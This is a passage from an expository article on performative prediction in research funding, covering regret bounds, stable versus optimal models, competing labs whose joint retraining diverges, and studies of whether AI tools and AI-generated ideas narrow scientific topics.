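| 100 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The last column is the paper's general bound applied to this example, (ln T + 1)/T. A fixed forecast of ½ would lose 0.25 per round, so a lab that uses only the latest data has an average regret of 0.75 over any even number of rounds.

The field keeps swinging even after the forecasts settle down. The lab still backs the topic whenever its forecast is above ½, which happens every second year, so outside groups flood in and leave exactly as before. The only change is that the results no longer surprise the lab, because it now expects about half of the projects to succeed. If the lab had many similar topics, it could draw a model separately for each, and it would then back about half of them at any time. Each topic's groups would have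 a steadier environment only if the lab kept the same draw for several years.

### How many rounds a lab gets

A lab that refits its predictor once a year gets ten rounds in a decade, but in the cut-off example, training on all past data takes about 280 rounds to bring the average regret down to 0.01.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a much faster method. The method picks each model so that the response rules out a large part of the remaining range, then calculates the mixture weights at the end. With one parameter, this amounts to repeated halving. The lab would try 0.5, see an outcome of 1 and move up to 0.75, then see an outcome of 0 and move down to 0.625, and so on. After six rounds it would have tried 0.5 and 0.516, which lie on either side of the jump, and an even mixture of those two forecasts is stable to within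 0.008.

With d parameters and a permitted error of e, the method needs about d × ln(1/e) rounds, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For 20 parameters and an error of 0.01, it needs roughly 90. Farina and Perdomo also proved that when the required accuracy is high, no method can guarantee far fewer rounds for every possible response. They have in mind organisations such as a large social media platform, which might introduce a new model a few dozen times a year and could finish in about three years. A lab that refits its model once a year would need about 90 years. Each round also requires enough data to estimate how the loss changes with the parameters. For an error of 0.01, that takes at least on the order of a hundred cases per round, and a lab may have results for only a few dozen research directions.

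The loss must also be convex in the parameters, which rules out most neural networks. Farina and Perdomo describe a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least 0.25.

If ρ is at most 1, the lab doesn't have to keep choosing at random, because the average of the models in the mixture this method finds is approximately stable. Averaging doesn't work in the cut-off example. The average of 0.5 and 0.516 is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the outcome would always be 0, and a forecast of 0 would fit it perfectly.

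The basic result also ignores the lasting effects of earlier models on the field. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends the result to data that depend on every model used so far, but then guarantees only that no fixed model would have fitted the past data better. Drawing from the same models in future might still work badly.

### Whether stability is worth having

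Stability is easier to certify than optimality, and it is easier to reach because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the main methods require only retraining. A lab with a stable predictor also has no reason to keep revising its priorities, which would help outside groups that have to plan several years ahead.

The main argument against stability is that a stable model can be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with an example that applies naturally to research. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be how much effort a lab commits to a topic, and let z be the payoff per unit of effort. The lab's loss is its costs minus its returns, ½θ² − θz. Suppose the payoff per unit is proportional to the lab's effort, with z = 0.8θ.

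Full commitment costs 0.5 and returns 0.8, a net gain of 0.3. But if the lab treats the observed payoff of 0.8 as fixed, it will calculate that its best commitment is 0.8. The payoff then falls to 0.64, so the lab cuts its commitment to 0.64, and so on towards zero. At zero commitment the payoff is also zero, so the lab sees no reason to return to the topic. Zero commitment is the only stable model, and it has the highest loss of any. The lab ends up there even though ρ is 0.8 and the convergence theorem therefore applies.

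Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are never more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This guarantees that they are close when ε is small. In this example, the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because the whole range of θ is only 1.

Training on all past data, a no-regret method, slows the decline but doesn't stop it. After ten refits the commitment is 0.54 instead of 0.11, but it is still falling towards zero. At zero the lab has no further regret, because regret compares models on the data that the lab's own choices produced, and in those data the topic yields nothing. This outcome resembles what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which people's beliefs fit everything they observe but may be wrong about what they never try.

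Checking the forecasts more carefully won't reveal the mistake either. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the projects it gives a 30% chance succeed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can be calibrated overall and within every subgroup and still have the highest possible loss.

Hardt is more optimistic about what retraining can learn when a lab's influence is strong. Suppose a direction's average payoff is its own quality, q, plus b times the lab's forecast for it. If the lab minimizes squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared forecast, each refit turns a forecast f into (q + bf)/(1 + δ). When the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ, the forecasts settle at q/(1 + δ − b). These forecasts are generally wrong, but they rank the directions correctly because each one is the direction's quality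 divided by the same positive number. This holds even if the forecasts affect payoffs far more than quality does.

A lab that needs only the ranking could instead rescale its forecasts to the same overall size after each refit. This works for any positive b but can be slow. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the quality signal, each round is guaranteed to remove only a tenth of the error.

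The ranking can be wrong if feedback differs between directions. Suppose direction A has a quality of 0.2 and no feedback, while B has a quality of 0.1 and b = 2. With δ = 2, the forecasts settle at 0.067 for A and 0.1 for B, so the lab ranks the worse direction first. Hardt's result also requires every direction to have some quality that doesn't depend on the forecast, so that retraining can detect it. The topic in the previous example has none. Every direction must also keep appearing in the data. If the lab and the field both abandon one, no penalty or rescaling can recover its quality.

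### What exploration costs

A lab could back some neglected directions at random to keep them in the data. Miller and colleagues propose a similar procedure, in which an organisation estimates how the data respond to different models and then chooses the model that would do best given that response. In the commitment example, the lab would try several values of θ, find that the payoff per unit is 0.8θ, and calculate that full commitment is best.

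Small trials may not reveal a topic's value. A commitment of 0.1 yields a net gain of only 0.003, so a lab that tried only this would probably drop the topic. Trying 0.2 as well would show that the return per unit doubles when the commitment doubles, but noise could easily hide such a small difference. And if a topic yielded nothing until the lab committed at least half its possible effort, every smaller trial would wrongly make it look worthless.

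The lab loses more from a larger trial when the topic is worthless. Suppose a fifth of neglected topics are like the one in the example and the rest yield nothing at any level of commitment. The lab picks a neglected topic and tries a random commitment between 0 and 1 in each of three years. On average, it gains 0.3 over the trial if the topic is good and loses 0.5 if it is worthless, so the expected loss is 0.34. After the trial, the lab fully commits to the topic if it is good, for an expected gain of 0.06 a year. It therefore takes almost six more years to recover the expected loss. If the field changes enough in that time to make the results obsolete, the lab would have done better not to explore.

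This calculation leaves out the cost to other researchers. An outside group that follows the lab could spend a whole grant on a worthless topic. As with the lottery described earlier, announcing that the choice was random might keep groups away, and then the trial wouldn't show how well the topic does when they work on it too.

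## Several labs, and many groups advised by the same model

The convergence condition for one lab treats the other labs as a fixed part of the environment. In practice, researchers follow several labs, and each lab may retrain a payoff predictor on results that the others have influenced. Competition can reduce each lab's performative power, P, without reducing the labs' combined effect on the field.

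### What competition does to power

In the earlier case of two firms competing for applicants, Hardt and colleagues found that each firm's P is zero for actions that don't lose money. The firms are perfect substitutes, so if both set high thresholds, either can attract every applicant by lowering its own slightly. However much applicants value being accepted, the firms undercut each other until a lower threshold would lose money. This is similar to Bertrand competition in economics, in which two sellers of the same product are enough to push its price down to cost.

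Competition weakens power more gradually if participants divide evenly among C firms and stay with their firm whatever it does. A firm that changes its model then reaches 1/C of the participants, so it has 1/C of a monopolist's effect. If all C firms change their models together, which they could do without merging, they reach everyone and have the same power as a monopolist. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership, in which a few large investors hold shares in many competitors, as one reason firms might collude.

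The earlier biased-coin example shows how this changes the models labs choose. Suppose C labs divide the projects evenly. Each picks the θ with the lowest loss over all projects, allowing for its own effect on the data and taking the other labs' models as given. They all end up choosing θ = μ/(1 − ε(1 + 1/C)). The table uses μ = 0.2 and self-fulfilling feedback of ε = 0.2.

| Labs | θ | Actual success, unfavoured type |
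|---|---|---|
| One, or any number acting together | 0.333 | 23.3% |
| Two | 0.286 | 24.3% |
| Four | 0.267 | 24.7% |
| Ten | 0.256 | 24.9% |
| Very many | 0.250 | 25.0% |

A single lab chooses the optimal model, while a large number of competing labs approach the stable one. Hardt and colleagues proved that this happens whenever participants divide evenly and the labs share a loss function. If four competing labs started acting together, they would steer the field further towards predictable outcomes, and unfavoured projects would succeed less often. The difference is small here but can be large when the stable and optimal models are far apart.

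Hardt and colleagues also showed that, in equilibrium, a firm could reduce its loss on the existing data by at most LP, where P is the firm's own power and L is the constant from the bound on steering. So if every lab has little power, each lab's model is close to the best fit for the data it sees, as if no one were influencing the field. The labs might still move the field a long way together.

### Which assumptions fit research labs

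Perfect substitution is most plausible for tools. If two labs sell access to equally good models and one withdraws, research groups can switch to the other and keep their topics. Perfect substitution fits published results less well, because a group can read both labs' papers instead of choosing one.

The even split better describes groups that each depend on one lab for funding or software, although labs would rarely have equal numbers of followers. If groups respond equally strongly, a lab that 40% of them follow has four times the power of one that 10% follow.

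Many groups watch several labs at once, which neither model allows. Suppose 30 of 100 groups work on a topic as long as at least one of two labs backs it. If both labs back it, either could withdraw without any group leaving, so each lab's separate effect is zero. If both withdrew, all 30 groups would leave, so their joint effect is 0.30. Now suppose the groups work on the topic only while both labs back it. Either lab could then drive away all 30 by withdrawing, so each has a separate effect of 0.30, and their joint effect is also 0.30. Adding the separate effects gives zero in the first case and 0.60 in the second, although the joint effect is 0.30 in both. To find out how far a set of labs could move a field, an investigator has to estimate the effect of their joint actions.

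### Four labs that are each stable alone

Labs can also move a field together without agreeing to. Suppose four labs each have a share s of 0.2 and a feedback strength k of 2, and train on the same record of payoffs. The remaining fifth of the data responds to none of them. With μ = 1, the average payoff is

1 + 0.4(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄).

If one lab retrains while the others keep their forecasts fixed, its convergence ratio is 0.4. Each lab could check this and correctly conclude that its own retraining would settle. But if all four retrain each year, they fit the same average, so their forecasts are identical from the first refit onwards. When that shared forecast rises by one unit, the average payoff rises by 1.6, and the next forecast rises by the same amount. In the table, every forecast starts at zero and stays there for labs that don't retrain.

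| Labs retraining | Joint ratio | Forecasts in rounds 0 to 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0, 1, 1.40, 1.56, 1.62, 1.65 | Settles at 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0, 1, 1.80, 2.44, 2.95, 3.36 | Settles at 5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.20, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 | Runs away |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0, 1, 2.60, 5.16, 9.26, 15.81 | Runs away |

The third lab raises the labs' total share from 0.4 to 0.6, past the critical share of 0.5. Each lab's retraining would be safe if no other lab retrained.

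No single lab can solve the problem either. If one of the four stopped retraining, the other three would still have a joint ratio of 1.2, so at least two would have to stop. All four could instead add the penalty for extreme forecasts described earlier. A lab with a ratio of only 0.4 might notice that its forecasts changed 60% more each year than the year before. It would then know that something else was moving the data, but not whether it was the other labs.

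Retraining in turn helps only when the feedback is crowding. With k = −2, four labs that retrain at the same time produce forecasts of 0, 1, −0.6, 1.96 and so on, with the swings growing each time. If they retrain one at a time and the field responds fully in between, the forecasts settle, because each lab sees the effect of the previous lab's correction before making its own. With k = 2, the forecasts diverge whether the labs retrain together or in turn.

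### Conditions for several predictors at once

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, gave a general condition for this kind of retraining to settle. One of their examples is a set of navigation apps whose route recommendations jointly determine the traffic that all of them forecast. They treat the parameters of all the models as one long list. Let εᵢ be the most that lab i's data can shift per unit of change in the whole list, and let ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ. If

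√(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ²) < 1,

retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium, meaning a set of models that each fit the data they jointly produce. The proof is the same contraction argument as for one lab, except that it combines the labs' shifts by Pythagoras's theorem. In the four-lab example, a one-unit change in the list could mean that each forecast moves by half a unit. This moves the average payoff by 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the most that any one-unit change can move it. Each ρᵢ is therefore 0.8, and the left side of the condition is again 1.6.

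Narang and colleagues assume that the players can see each other's models, but labs could not do this if they kept their payoff predictors secret. A lab can still retrain without knowing anything about the other labs' models if its loss depends only on its own forecasts and the data.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* uses a matrix to record how much each lab affects the others. The entry in row i and column j is the most that lab i's refit can move per unit of change in lab j's model. Retraining settles if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which each round multiplies a disturbance in the long run, is below 1. For the four labs, every entry is 0.4 and the spectral radius is 1.6, so this condition agrees with the one from Narang and colleagues.

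The two conditions can give different results when influence is uneven. Suppose each of four labs affects only the next one in a ring, with a strength of 0.6. A disturbance shrinks to 60% of its size at each step, so the spectral radius is 0.6 and retraining settles. The left side of the other condition is 1.2, so that condition does not guarantee that retraining settles.

The matrix also shows that a dominant lab can strongly affect other labs' forecasts without making retraining unstable. Suppose a large lab moves a small lab's forecast by 3 units for each unit of change in its own, and each lab's effect on its own forecast is 0.5. If the small lab has no effect on the large one, the spectral radius is only 0.5, so retraining is stable. But if the large lab's forecast is off by one unit, the small lab's will be off by 3 units after one refit, still 3 after two and 1.5 after four. With annual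 refits, the small lab would spend years recovering from the large lab's error.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* constructs cases above the threshold in which every learning method does badly for a while, even if the labs pool their observations. The labs are in one of two situations whose stable equilibria are far apart, and noise keeps them from telling which. The proof covers at most 1/(2(r − 1)) rounds, where r is the spectral radius. That is ten rounds when r is 1.05 but less than one when r is 1.6, so the result matters mainly just above the threshold.

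The matrix would be hard to use for real labs, since four labs give it sixteen entries and each is a separate causal effect. In *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) track how much the slope of each player's loss changes during retraining, instead of measuring how far the data move. They then make the losses more strongly curved until a condition like the one above holds. In their experiments, which included pricing by ride-sharing companies, this method gave lower losses and faster convergence than earlier methods. But their estimate comes from models the players have already tried, so it could miss a steeper response to models they haven't. The method also requires every player to change its loss, which rival labs might not do.

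### Small steps and chaos

Labs might try to avoid instability by revising their models only a little each time. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied this approach in a setting with crowding, where several agents forecast the same outcome and the outcome falls as their forecasts rise. In every round, each agent moves its model part of the way towards a better fit, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. However much influence the agents have, the forecasts settle if the learning rates are low enough and some technical conditions hold.

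However, Piliouras and Yu proved that for any fixed learning rate, the forecasts can become chaotic once the agents' combined influence is large enough, whether because one agent is powerful or because there are many weak ones. Chaos here means that for some uncountable set of starting points, the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again. Small errors in measuring the current state would then make long-range prediction impossible.

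In their simulations with a learning rate of 0.05, the forecasts were chaotic when the combined influence was 14. Their equation implies that the stable model stops attracting nearby forecasts when the combined influence reaches about 8.5. If each agent had an influence of 1, eight agents could settle but nine could not. Halving the learning rate would raise the limit to about 18. Lower learning rates therefore allow more labs to settle, but each lab chooses only its own rate, and the limit depends on the rates of all the labs.

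*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives a guarantee that holds regardless of how many labs there are or how much influence they have. If every lab uses a no-regret method and losses are bounded, an even mixture of all the rounds so far is approximately stable for every lab at once. Each lab can run such a method using only its own data. But to reproduce the mixture, competing labs would have to coordinate so that they all use their models from the same randomly chosen round. If each lab drew a round independently, the combination might not be stable.

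### When many groups ask the same model

Labs that use the same model are linked more tightly than labs that train on the same data. If the four labs in the example all bought their payoff predictor from a fifth company, 80% of the data would respond to that company's model. Its convergence ratio would be 1.6, so the company could destabilise the field without doing any research itself.

Outside groups could become linked in the same way by asking one AI model what to study. People still make most of the choices in AI research, but suppose that 40 of a field's 100 groups consult the same model, with ten of them working on each of four topics, A to D. If half of the ten groups on each topic follow the model's advice to work on B, 15 groups move to B and the five followers already there stay.

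By the definition of P, the lab that trains the model has the power, even if it did not intend the model to favour B or does not know that it does. The lab could release a version that recommends C instead, which would move all 20 followers, so its P_topic is at least 0.20 if the action set includes that release. A group that uses the model can change only its own topic.

The lab has this power only because groups follow the advice. P_topic would fall to zero if they all ignored it, but only from 0.20 to 0.19 if one group did. As with the firm whose applicants pay to change their features, the lab's power would also depend on the alternatives. If another model gave equally good advice, groups could switch to it when the lab's model began to steer them badly.

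Competition would not restore variety if the rival's model also recommended B. If groups could switch freely between the two models, withdrawing only one would not change their topics. Withdrawing both would return the 15 groups to their earlier choices, so the advice caused all of the concentration on B. A field can therefore converge on one topic even when no single lab has much power to prevent it.

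An AI model can also tailor its advice to each user. Hardt and colleagues proved that, in their model of applicants, a firm has the most power when it can set a different rule for each person. A single threshold mainly affects people close to it, whereas an individual rule can push each person as far as they are willing to go. An AI model could give each group the suggestion that group was most likely to accept, while a public announcement gives everyone the same message. This could increase a lab's power without narrowing the field, since the lab could use tailored advice to spread groups across neglected topics.

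### Whether AI tools narrow science

The largest study of AI and the range of research topics is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, excluding computer science and mathematics. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI methods, or 0.75% of the total. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

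To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each sample of papers to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. They were also less evenly spread, which helps corroborate the result because the distance measure depends on only one paper in each sample.

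Hao and colleagues found that the range of topics was 4.63% narrower in AI papers than in other papers, which they describe as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so this result does not mean that the range of topics in science as a whole shrank by 4.63%.

The study also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without building on each other's results. However, an AI paper and the papers citing it covered a range 3.46% wider than a non-AI paper and the papers citing it, so individual AI papers do not seem to lead to narrower follow-up work.

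Researchers used AI more on topics with plentiful data, while their use of it was almost unrelated to a topic's earlier impact and funding. This suggests that scientists choose topics where the tools work, which is a different mechanism from many people taking the same advice. Most of the tools were older methods for analysing data, such as support vector machines. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

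Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2 had the opposite effect on basic research, which shifted towards less-studied proteins. The two results are compatible if researchers choose topics where data is available. An AI tool may then narrow a field when it needs existing data and broaden it when it provides new data. But Mohnen and Gans found a drop in new folds, which suggests that the type of research matters too.

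### How alike AI-generated research ideas are

Evidence about the ideas that AI models generate is more directly relevant to advice. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave language models a small set of related work that plausibly preceded a real paper and asked for a research idea. It then compared the models' ideas with those in the papers, classifying each idea by the kind of opportunity it pursued and the kind of method it used. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range of both, across model families and scientific fields. They concentrated on combining and synthesising existing work.

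This comparison is relevant to groups that share an adviser because it is between ideas from many researchers and ideas from a few models. But it measures the type of idea, not its topic. Two groups could both get the suggestion to combine existing methods, one for protein design and the other for weather forecasting, and P_topic would count them as working on different topics.

Other studies have found that AI-generated ideas are less varied outside research too. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets, including business ideas and unusual uses for everyday objects, and found that AI ideas were significantly more alike than human ones. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people using ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model gave different people similar suggestions.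 Consulting several models may not help much, since *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers gave similar answers, which leaned heavily towards digital technology.

Some experiments have found that research ideas generated by AI match or approach those of human experts in novelty and feasibility. This is compatible with the findings on variety, because judges in such studies rate ideas one at a time. If a model gave 50 groups the same idea, each group's judges could rate it as highly novel, but the field would gain only one new idea.

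None of these studies shows how many groups changed topic because of a model's advice, so none estimates P_topic. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* notes that most earlier work compared purely human writing with purely AI writing, which leaves out what people do with a model's suggestions. A group might reject a suggestion or use it only to learn what other groups are likely to try.

A company that runs a widely used model could measure part of the effect much as Powermeter did for search. When two topics suit a group equally well, the company could randomly choose which one the model lists first, then record which one the group asks about next. Many groups would ask the model for topics, and the company would see their first reactions within minutes. It would have to wait two years to see what the groups were studying by then, and in that time they would also have influenced one another.
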